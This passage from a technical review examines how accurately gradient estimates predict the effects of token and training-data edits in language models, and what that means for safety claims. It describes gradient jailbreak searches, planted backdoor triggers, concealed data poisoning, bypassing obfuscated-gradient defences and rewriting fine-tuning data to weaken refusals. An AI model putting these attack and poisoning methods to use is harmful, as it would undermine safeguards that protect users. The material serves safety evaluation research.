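$$\min\left(1,\; e^{f(x')-f(x)}\,\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

If the sampler rejects the edit, it keeps the old text for another round. The acceptance formula uses the exact change in $f$, and the ratio of proposal probabilities corrects for edits that the gradient proposes too often. In the long run, the sampler therefore visits each text with the right frequency even if the gradient estimates are poor, but this may take a very long time.

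We can see this in the soup example by setting $f$ to minus the loss. The table shows one round that starts from "warm".

| Proposed token | Estimated change in $f$ | Chance of being proposed | Chance of acceptance | Correct long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | +1 | 6% | 100% | 24% |
| cold | +3 | 17% | 100% | 66% |
| blue | +6 | 77% | 2% | 0.4% |

The sampler usually proposes "blue" and almost always rejects it, so it leaves "warm" in only 25% of rounds. If it proposed one of the three tokens at random, it would leave in 68% of rounds. Both versions eventually sample the tokens in the correct proportions, but the gradient makes the sampler slower in this example.

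Grathwohl and colleagues prove a limit on this loss of speed. Suppose the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and no proposed edit is longer than $D$. Then each step is at least

$$c = e^{-LD^2/2}$$

times as efficient as it would be if the proposals used exact effects. For a grid of interacting two-valued variables, they calculate that $c$ is 0.67. If the steps were twice as long, with the same $L$, $c$ would be 0.20, and if they were four times as long, 0.002. This is a worst-case guarantee, so a real sampler may do much better, but it guarantees little for edits as long as a typical token swap. The method did well in their experiments, which used models of images and other discrete data but no large language models.

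These samplers are also slow because they usually change one token at a time. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) notes that changing more than about five positions in one step takes a lot of extra computation.

### Tests on language models

Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, found that proposing tokens from the whole vocabulary by first-order estimate led to an acceptance rate close to zero. They solved this by adding a penalty for distance. With $U=-f$ and $\delta$ as the displacement between the old and new embeddings, their proposal is

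$$q(x'\mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\nabla U\cdot\delta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\lVert\delta\rVert_p^p\right)$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_p^p$ adds up the sizes of the entries of $\delta$, each raised to the power $p$. With $p=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the sampler in the soup example would propose "cold" 72% of the time, "hot" 27% and "blue" 1%. It would then leave "warm" in 86% of rounds.

A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the proposals closer to the current token, where the estimate is more accurate, but makes the sampler move less. Du and colleagues prove that a related sampler, which skips the acceptance step, needs exponentially more steps as $\alpha$ shrinks on a simple class of distributions. Reducing $\alpha$ until the estimate is reliable is therefore not a practical substitute for checking the exact effect.

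Several earlier text samplers had no such check. MuCoLa, from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), takes a noisy gradient step in embedding space and rounds the result to real tokens. In early experiments without rounding, most high-scoring texts were garbled. Du and colleagues show that even with rounding, MuCoLa converges to the wrong distribution. On GPT-2, its texts approached the correct average log-probability but never reached it, whereas texts from the corrected samplers reached it.

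They also used the samplers to write restaurant reviews about a given type of food. For each method, a separate classifier judged whether 140 short texts were on topic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the language model, so lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Method | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 12% | 5.1 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 |
| SVS, another earlier sampler | 92% | 13.9 |
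| Corrected sampler, all positions at once | 96% | 6.8 |
| Same, then one position at a time | 99% | 5.2 |

The last method switches to single edits because the parallel sampler proposed at most one change per round once a sentence had largely formed, and it proposed none in about 15% of rounds.

These results are good evidence for the corrected samplers as a whole, but they don't show how much the gradient contributes. The GPT-2 experiments didn't test random proposals with the same acceptance step, although Du and colleagues expect that this step would reject nearly all of them. On a toy model with two possible tokens, a standard sampler without gradients did about as well as theirs.

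### Choosing tokens for a steering vector

Gradients can also help change a model's behaviour without rewriting its prompt. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, use them to choose which tokens to compare when building a steering vector. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of 50 examples, take the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one.
2. Use integrated gradients to find the three tokens that most favour the preferred response and the three that most favour the other.
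3. Replace each group with a neutral baseline, run the model again, and record how its internal state at the last token changes in every layer.
4. For each group, find the main direction that these changes share across the examples, and subtract one direction from the other to get the steering vector.
5. Add the vector at every layer while the model writes, and rescale the internal state to its original length.

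The gradient is used only to choose the tokens, and the changes that form the vector are measured by running the model. If the tokens were badly chosen, the measurements would still be accurate, but they would be for the wrong edit. To check the choices, Nguyen and colleagues removed the selected tokens. Removing those with negative scores raised the model's preference for the better response, and removing those with positive scores lowered it. The scores therefore had the right sign for each group as a whole, but this doesn't show that the chosen tokens were the most influential.

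On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 34.2% to 47.4%. CAA, which builds its vector from pairs of good and bad responses without scoring tokens, reached 44.6%. Accuracy on Toxigen, a test about toxic language, rose from 51.2% to 61.0%, compared with 58.9% for CAA. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector built from Toxigen lowered toxicity from 4.18 to 1.15 on a different set of prompts, while CAA lowered it to 2.89.

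Nguyen and colleagues' steering method left Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, almost unchanged at 69.2%, whereas CAA lowered it to 51.5%. They attribute the difference to choosing tokens selectively. But Llama also scored 69.2% with ICV, an earlier steering method that doesn't choose tokens by gradient, so a model can keep its general abilities without gradient-based token selection. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the token scores can vary with the model and the baseline, and that changing internal states based on those scores may not correct the behaviour.

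## Estimating the effect of changing the training text

Editing a training document changes the model itself, whereas the edits so far change what a trained model reads or computes. Measuring the exact effect requires retraining the model, but gradients can estimate it without this step. Most tests of these estimates remove whole documents rather than change words within them.

### Changing an example's weight

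An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted this tool from statistics to modern machine learning.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the model's internal weights) that give the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. If example $z$ gets an extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters become

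$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n L(z_j,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At the original minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds $\varepsilon\nabla_\theta L(z)$, so the parameters must move until the other term cancels it. A small move $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient of the average loss by $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that loss with respect to the parameters. Setting $H\Delta\theta=-\varepsilon\nabla_\theta L(z)$ gives

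$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The inverse Hessian converts the gradient from one example into the distance the parameters move before the gradient from the rest of the training data cancels it. The parameters move far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and very little in directions where it curves steeply.

Let $f$ be the output of interest, such as the loss on a test question. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to the example's weight is

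$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal I_f(z)/n$.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which is its prediction for every training example. The examples are the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 4, and the loss is half the squared error. The best parameter is the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 4 = −1, so the formula predicts that removing that example will change the parameter by −0.25. The exact change is −0.33, because the remaining three numbers average 2.67.

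The estimate is too small because it keeps the old Hessian, which still includes the removed example's contribution. In ordinary linear regression, the estimate falls short by a fraction that, averaged over the examples, equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, here a quarter. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing examples when a model has many parameters relative to its examples, even in models as simple as logistic regression. With few parameters and many examples, the estimate can be very good. When Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing the most influential examples closely matched the effects of retraining without them.

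### Rewriting an example

Rewriting a document takes away the old version's push on the parameters and adds the new version's. If $z'$ is the new version, the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z')-\nabla_\theta L(z)\big)$$

Koh and Liang point out that the formula works for changes of any size, including changes to discrete text, because it gradually moves weight from the old document to the new one without moving the text through embedding space. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) extends the formula to several rewritten texts by adding up their gradient differences.

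In the example, changing the last number from 4 to 1 lowers the average by 0.75. The formula predicts exactly this change because the number of examples stays the same and the loss has constant curvature.

But the formula needs a new training gradient for every version of the document. With Llama-3's vocabulary, a 500-token document has 64 million possible single-token replacements. Ranking them all requires a second linear step, from the token's embedding to the training gradient:

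$$\Delta f\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}H^{-1}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial e_i}\nabla_\theta L(z)\right](e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

The bracket records how the training gradient for every parameter changes with every number in the embedding at position $i$. That table would be enormous, but nobody needs to build it. With $v=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac1n\,(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_{e_i}\big(v\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z)\big)$$

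The product $v\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is a single number, so one more backward pass gives its gradient at every position. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a token in a prompt.

Suppose the last number in the example is the square of a token's embedding. The old token's embedding is 2, which gives 4, and the new token's embedding is −1, which gives 1.

| Change to the last example | Estimated change in the parameter | Exact change |
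|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Replace it, using the new example's gradient | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Replace it, using the combined formula | −3 | −0.75 |

The slope of the square at 2 is 4, so the estimate for a step of −3 is a drop of 12, but the square drops by only 3, from 4 to 1. The combined estimate is four times too large even though the training part of the formula is exact here.

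In a real model, each link in the chain can fail:

| Link | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| From the document's weight to the parameters | Training stopped before reaching a minimum, the inverse Hessian is only approximate, or the edits cover many documents |
| From the token to the training gradient | The new token is too far away for the slope at the old one to hold |
| From the parameters to the output | The output levels off, or the loss is a poor stand-in for the behaviour |

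The combined formula also leaves out part of an edit's effect, because the embedding gradient covers only the token's role as context for later tokens. The token is also a target that the model has to predict from the tokens before it. Changing the target changes the training loss directly, so an accurate estimate has to add that effect separately.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a large language model it is far too big to store, let alone invert. The usual substitutes are:

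- GradSim drops the Hessian and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the test question's.
- TrackStar compresses the gradients and corrects for the directions in which they commonly vary.
- K-FAC treats each of the model's weight matrices separately and approximates its part of the Hessian by a product of two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC adds a further correction.

For a weight matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 numbers, the part of the exact Hessian for that matrix has about 17.6 trillion entries, while K-FAC's two matrices have about 18 million in total. But K-FAC ignores how parameters in different matrices interact.

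A better approximation wouldn't solve every problem, because the derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, and developers rarely train language models that far. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that the Hessian may then have no inverse, or may have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions. Damping, which adds a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal, makes it invertible but changes what the formula estimates. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) explains that the damped estimate approximates how the model would respond to the example while staying close to its current predictions and parameters. This response can differ from the result of retraining without the example.

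Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, summarise *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* as finding that three common approximations were poor at detecting harmful training data and planted backdoors. They argue that the choice of layers partly explains this poor performance. In their own tests, gradients from the middle attention layers identified damaging examples better than gradients from the embedding layer.

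### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the Hessian of the final model altogether. They treat the whole training run as one long calculation whose inputs include a weight for each example. Their method, MAGIC, then works backwards:

1. Start from the finished model and compute the gradient of the output of interest.
2. Go back one training step and compute how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the output.
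3. Use the chain rule to carry the gradient back to the model as it was before that step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The result is the exact slope of the output with respect to each example's weight, even if training hasn't reached a minimum. The predicted effect of removing an example is still a first-order estimate, because removal changes the weight all the way from 1 to 0.

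Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by retraining the model with different random subsets of the training data removed, then computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues repeated the test in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), retraining 300 models for each share of data removed.

| Test | Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
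|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 0.97 | – |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier | 0.96 | – |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning on stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Chen, Golubovic and colleagues | Image classifier | 0.91 | 0.78 |

In the first image test, existing methods reached only 0.25, and on Gemma they did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the other methods' predictions weren't of the right order of magnitude. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, which they attribute to curvature. Its accuracy didn't fall in the later language model test when 5% of the data was removed, perhaps because fine-tuning changed the model's weights only slightly.

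These are the best results for any training-data estimate described here, but the predictions are about one particular run, because the retrained models start from the same parameters and see the data in the same order. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the examples causes only a small change in the slopes. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but this leaves out the effect of the earlier data. Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so neither shows how well MAGIC would trace a model's behaviour to its original training text.

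Random removal is also a fairly easy test. Removing one percent of the 2,048 training examples in the story experiment takes out about 20, and errors in their individual scores can partly cancel. A high correlation across random subsets therefore doesn't establish that the scores are equally accurate for the few top-ranked examples, which are the ones an investigator would look at.

Each test question needs its own backward pass through training, which in practice takes three to five times as long as the training. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by measuring weighted combinations of questions and then reconstructing the individual scores. But for 500 questions in the story experiment, using 100 passes lowered the correlation from 0.995 to 0.55.

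MAGIC could in principle compute slopes with respect to a training document's embeddings as well as its weight. This would remove the error introduced by the inverse Hessian, but replacing a token would still move its embedding a long way.

### Whether high-scoring examples are relevant

MAGIC's cost makes it impractical for many questions about a large training set, so investigators usually use the approximations and read the highest-scoring examples. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether such examples actually contain what the model needed to learn:

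1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training text that contains it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another on only the text without the property.
3. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
4. Rank the training examples by influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

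One study trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. To isolate the property that distinguishes a correct sentence from a nearly identical incorrect one, it ranked training examples by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.

The results depended heavily on the property. With the largest training set, the best method reached 86% for quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for the word order of certain questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% on one training set and 26% on another.

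Of the three gradient methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest overall. Keyword search beat all three on reflexives, with a perfect score. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive, so searching for that word is enough.

Many of the other top examples were related to the question. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, while 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments also ranked highly. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to rescaling all gradients to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a fragment than in a long sentence.

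The retraining step confirms that the separated text as a whole had an effect. It works less well for facts, where removing the relevant text lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and only 52 facts on one training set and 261 on the other met the condition in step 3. Sindlinger and colleagues also did not retrain without the ten highest-scoring examples, so some examples that lack the property may have had a larger effect than some that have it.

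Sindlinger and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Dai and colleagues ran a removal test on 15 grammatical phenomena. Among the sentences their grammar filters hadn't matched, Dai and colleagues removed the most influential ones, and accuracy fell by more than when they removed the same number of random sentences. Influence scores can therefore identify useful indirect evidence, even if someone reading the ten highest-scoring sentences wouldn't recognise it.

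### Reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared different changes to the same training examples. They wanted to make four language models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, either more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples estimated to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% estimated to discourage it most. They then deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the answers, and retrained the models after each change with the data in the same order.

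Deleting or doubling training examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Replacing the answers in the examples worked much better. The models refused more often when the new answers were refusals and less often when they weren't, and the effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, where a higher score means a safer model, the unmodified fine-tuned model scored 0.841.

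| Change | Supposedly helpful examples | Supposedly harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten not to refuse | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

"Helpful" and "harmful" here refer to the examples' predicted effect on refusal, not their content. Doubling the helpful examples or deleting the harmful ones should have raised the score, and the opposite changes should have lowered it. Only one of these four predictions was right, and the score changed so little each time that the differences may be noise.

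In the last row, rewriting influential examples did more damage than rewriting random ones, so the selection had some value, but the difference varied by test. On one set of jailbreak prompts, rewriting the helpful examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random examples lowered it almost as far, to 0.346.

The replacement formula suggests why rewriting an example has a larger effect than deleting or doubling it. If the model already gives the original answer a high probability, the example's gradient is small, so deleting or doubling it changes little. Rewriting can introduce an answer with a low probability, which has a large gradient. Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new answers, keeping the model and the approximate Hessian fixed. The scores rose sharply when the answers were rewritten towards the target behaviour, and the examples originally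 scored as discouraging that behaviour shifted most in its favour.

The difference between the new and old scores is the replacement formula's estimate, up to the factor $1/n$, so the formula agreed with retraining on the direction of the effect. The original influence score instead predicts the effect of a small change in weight, and Luo and colleagues warn against treating rewriting as a test of that score.

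Their poor results for deletion seem to conflict with MAGIC's near-perfect ones, but the experiments differ. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC instead of exact slopes, changed examples from the extremes of the ranking instead of random ones, and measured the model's refusals to answer instead of its loss on a given text. Running their experiment with MAGIC's scores would show how much of the gap comes from the approximate Hessian.

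### Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, applied influence estimates to a campaign in which volunteers made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare. They conclude that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle the subject. Three experiments support this conclusion to different degrees.

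The first used TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B to compare 36 sections from the campaign with 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the campaign's sections filled 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same companies and people, they filled 52%, about what would be expected by chance. This is an estimate from gradients, made without changing the training data or retraining the model.

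In the second, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 passages from the campaign and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then scored all of them with MAGIC. They did this with five data orders. Each time, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions all came from the campaign, compared with four to six of the top ten for general questions.

Each of the ten MAGIC runs was checked by leaving out five subsets of the passages, and in every run the predicted effects were in the right order. The published p-value for each run, below $10^{-23}$, is far too small, because five items in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of matching a given order. Ten perfect runs are still good evidence that MAGIC accurately predicted the effects of removing passages from this small fine-tuning set.

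The third experiment compared a model fine-tuned on the campaign's passages with one fine-tuned on the unrelated passages. On animal-welfare text, the first model had a perplexity of 8.4 and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 before fine-tuning. According to the abstract, this text was held out from training, but according to the methods section, the models were tested on the same two sets of passages used for training. If the methods section is correct, some of the first model's improvement may be memorisation.

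Retraining therefore confirmed that text about animal welfare helps a small model predict text about animal welfare. It didn't test the effect of the edits, which would require training one model on the articles from before the campaign and another on the edited versions. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also didn't measure what a chatbot tells its users. Their claim that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models is based on an argument about how much a larger training set would dilute the effect.

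### Tests of token-level estimates

The combined formula has had its clearest success on images. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used it to try to raise the probability that a classifier would assign a chosen wrong label to a test picture. It made small changes to 100 of the 45,000 training pictures, then repeated the last of ten passes through the data. The probability rose in all 2,000 experiments, and the share of test pictures that received the chosen label rose from 10% to 37%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so the formula found useful directions.

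Unlike pixels, tokens can't change by small amounts. In an experiment with small transformers that had learned a simple cipher, Rosser and colleagues added continuous changes to the token embeddings, so the altered training examples no longer corresponded to any text. In one detailed example, the targeted answer gained more than any other wrong answer, but the model remained confident in the right one. Their preliminary experiments with real tokens changed some predictions, but they describe the influence estimates there as less faithful. All these results concern whether the model moved in the intended direction, not how closely the predicted size of the change matched the actual one.

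Researchers can check a choice of token without fully retraining the model. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, note that the first-order approximation "may be loose", so they re-tested the 50 best-scored tokens at each position. Their re-test simulated a single training step, so it corrected errors in the token estimate but not in predicting a whole training run.

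Some influence methods score individual tokens, but these scores don't estimate the effect of editing a token. The training loss of a document is a sum over the tokens the model has to predict, so the document's influence score can be split into one part per token. Each part estimates what would happen if the model were trained slightly less on predicting that token, while the token stayed in the text as context for the others.

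Vitel and Chhabra also evaluated another score, taken from earlier work by Yeh and colleagues. For each token that occurs in both the training text and the test text, it multiplies the gradients of the token's embedding in the two texts, then adds up these products. If a training review uses the word "film" and the test review uses "movie", neither word contributes, even though they have similar meanings. Vitel and Chhabra evaluated the score by removing whole examples and retraining, so they didn't test whether it identifies the right tokens within an example.

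Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between token-level influence estimates and the effects of editing those tokens and retraining. Chen and colleagues retrained hundreds of models for their story experiment, which shows that such a comparison would be feasible on a small model. Retraining as many models, each with a different set of token replacements in the training text, would show how well the combined formula predicts the direction and size of the result.

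## Which conclusions about safety survive the error

Safety researchers use gradient estimates to support four kinds of claim, and an inaccurate estimate threatens them to different degrees.

| Claim | What an inaccurate estimate can do |
|---|---|
| This input causes the behaviour | Make the input harder to find, but not make the claim false |
| No input causes the behaviour | Hide an input that does |
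| The model has memorised this text, or has lost it | Make memorised text look forgotten |
| This token, component or document is unimportant | Hide an important one |

### An input that causes the behaviour

If a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when someone runs the model on it, the prompt works, whether a gradient, a random search or a person found it. The near-random rankings that Wang and colleagues measured are therefore no reason to doubt the successful attacks in the same experiments.

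The judge can still be wrong about what the model did. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) counted a reply as toxic if it contained a listed word. The paper found a few replies that this rule misjudged, including one in which the model took back an insult as a joke. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) used GPT-4 as the judge and found about 20% false positives on Claude 2.1 and under 5% on the other models.

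A single run may also be unrepresentative, because most deployed models choose their words partly at random. The claim is then about the probability of a harmful reply, which can be strictly bounded for a fixed prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) does this by exploring possible replies token by token and adding up their probabilities. If it has found harmless replies with a total probability of 90% and harmful ones with a total of 3%, the prompt's risk is between 3% and 10%. On models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also bounds the risk of a fixed prompt, but neither paper's bounds cover prompts that nobody has tried.

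### A search that finds nothing

Carlini and colleagues first tried two gradient-guided searches on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. ARCA uses a first-order estimate to shortlist token replacements, and GBDA adjusts mixtures of tokens. When the searches could change 30 tokens, ARCA made the model produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. These low rates could mean that the model was robust or that the searches were weak.

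To find out which, they built test cases that certainly had a solution:

1. Take a short passage from Wikipedia and put many different token sequences in front of it, up to a million of them.
2. Run GPT-2 on every combination and record the next token it produces.
3. Pick an output that appears for only about one sequence in a million.
4. Ask the search to find any sequence that produces this output.

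| Tokens the search could change | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better search missed more than two thirds of the solutions. Random guessing would have found most of them, given enough runs. If one sequence in a million works, three million random tries have a 95% chance of including one that works.

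At these rates, a failed search is only weak evidence that no harmful input exists. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search finds existing inputs 11.1% of the time, its failure lowers our estimate only to 47%. At 30.6%, the estimate falls to 41%. A search that finds 95% of existing inputs would lower it to 5%. But to know that a search is this good, we have to test it on cases with known solutions.

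Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would succeed on text models with safety training, and GCG soon did. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, almost every attack on Vicuna worked, even with tokens chosen at random. The two studies set different targets, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the earlier failed attacks were poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

GPT-2 is an old model and both searches are out of date, but the same problem appeared in a second experiment that was small enough to check completely. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed a few typing errors or synonyms in each text and ran small classifiers on every possible combination. This took up to 1.4 million runs for three typing errors in a film review sentence. They compared the results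 with those of a HotFlip search.

| Allowed edits | Training | Correct after HotFlip's edits | Correct after every allowed edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three typing errors, film reviews | Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Three typing errors, film reviews | Against HotFlip | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Three synonyms, film reviews | Against HotFlip | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Two typing errors, news | Against HotFlip | 85.5% | 81.6% |

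In the second row, HotFlip missed a harmful edit for about half of all sentences. Training against HotFlip raised accuracy by 38 points when HotFlip chose the edits but by only 16 points against all possible edits, so most of the gain was specific to HotFlip's search. With synonym substitutions, each sentence had at most 5,136 combinations, and HotFlip rarely missed a harmful edit.

The same thing can happen with language models. GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests to R2D2, a model trained to resist it, but a gradient-free attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 100%. Most of that success came from a differently structured prompt, and random search added the rest.

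Even a successful search can understate the worst case. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a contest to find triggers that the organisers had planted in five Llama-2 models. The contest gave lower scores to less safe replies. On one model, the winning entry lowered the average score from 2.78 to −6.30, but the planted trigger lowered it to −11.96.

### The earlier lesson from images

Research on image classifiers had already shown that a defence can defeat a gradient search without removing the classifier's weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that are missing, wrong, random, or too large or small to use. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

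Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before the classifier reads it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient predicts that no small change will matter. An attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat it in the backward pass as if it left the pixel unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to find a harmful change. If a defence instead alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

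Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of an obfuscated gradient:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one with access.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit on the changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack still fails sometimes when there is no limit at all.

A defence can show none of these signs and still appear strong because of a bad gradient (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*).

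Some of these signs appear in language models even when the developers have done nothing to hide the gradient. In several of the searches described earlier, random replacements matched or beat the gradient's choices on such models. The long distance between token embeddings is enough to make the gradient unreliable. A failed gradient search on text is therefore as weak as evidence of safety as a failed search on an image classifier with an obfuscated gradient.

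Attacks on images also suggest that harmful inputs exist even when a text search can't find them. Carlini and colleagues attacked four models that read both images and text, changing the image in small steps along the gradient, and succeeded every time. Each model converts the image into vectors, which it processes with the token embeddings. The attacks prove that some vectors cause the harmful behaviour, but not that any sequence of real tokens comes close enough to those vectors to cause it too.

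### Estimating how rare the behaviour is

Instead of asking whether any harmful input exists, an investigator can ask how often the behaviour would occur on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Ordinary sampling is slow if the answer is one in a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses the gradient to sample promising inputs more often. If $p_i(x)$ is the normal probability of token $x$ at position $i$, the method draws the token with probability

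$$q_i(x) \propto p_i(x)\,e^{s_i(x)/T}$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the gradient for that token averaged over recent samples, and $T$ controls how strongly the gradient affects the choice. Each sampled input then counts with a weight equal to its normal probability divided by its new one.

Suppose this makes the inputs that cause the behaviour 10,000 times as common, so they appear once in a hundred samples instead of once in a million. A thousand samples then contain about ten of them, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is (10 × 1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

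The weights make the estimate correct on average, however bad the gradient is. But if the gradient steers the sampling away from some of the inputs that cause the behaviour, most runs will miss those inputs and give an estimate that is too low. The estimate also depends on a distribution the investigator chooses, and someone trying to cause harm won't draw prompts from it.

### Memorised and removed text

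A gradient search can also test whether a model has memorised a text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose that a model has memorised a text from its training data if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

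where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the text and $|x^*|$ is the number in the shortest prompt that produces it. A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the search uses GCG, starting with five random tokens. If GCG finds a prompt that works, the search repeats with one token fewer; otherwise, it repeats with five more.

The search can only overestimate the length of the shortest prompt, so it can only underestimate the ratio. If it finds an 8-token prompt for a 24-token quotation, the true ratio is at least 3, and the model meets the definition. If the shortest prompt it finds has 30 tokens, the true ratio is at least 0.8, so the model may or may not meet the definition.

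Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public training data. The model met the definition for 47% of famous quotations. The search never found a shorter prompt for random strings of tokens or for news sentences published after the model's training.

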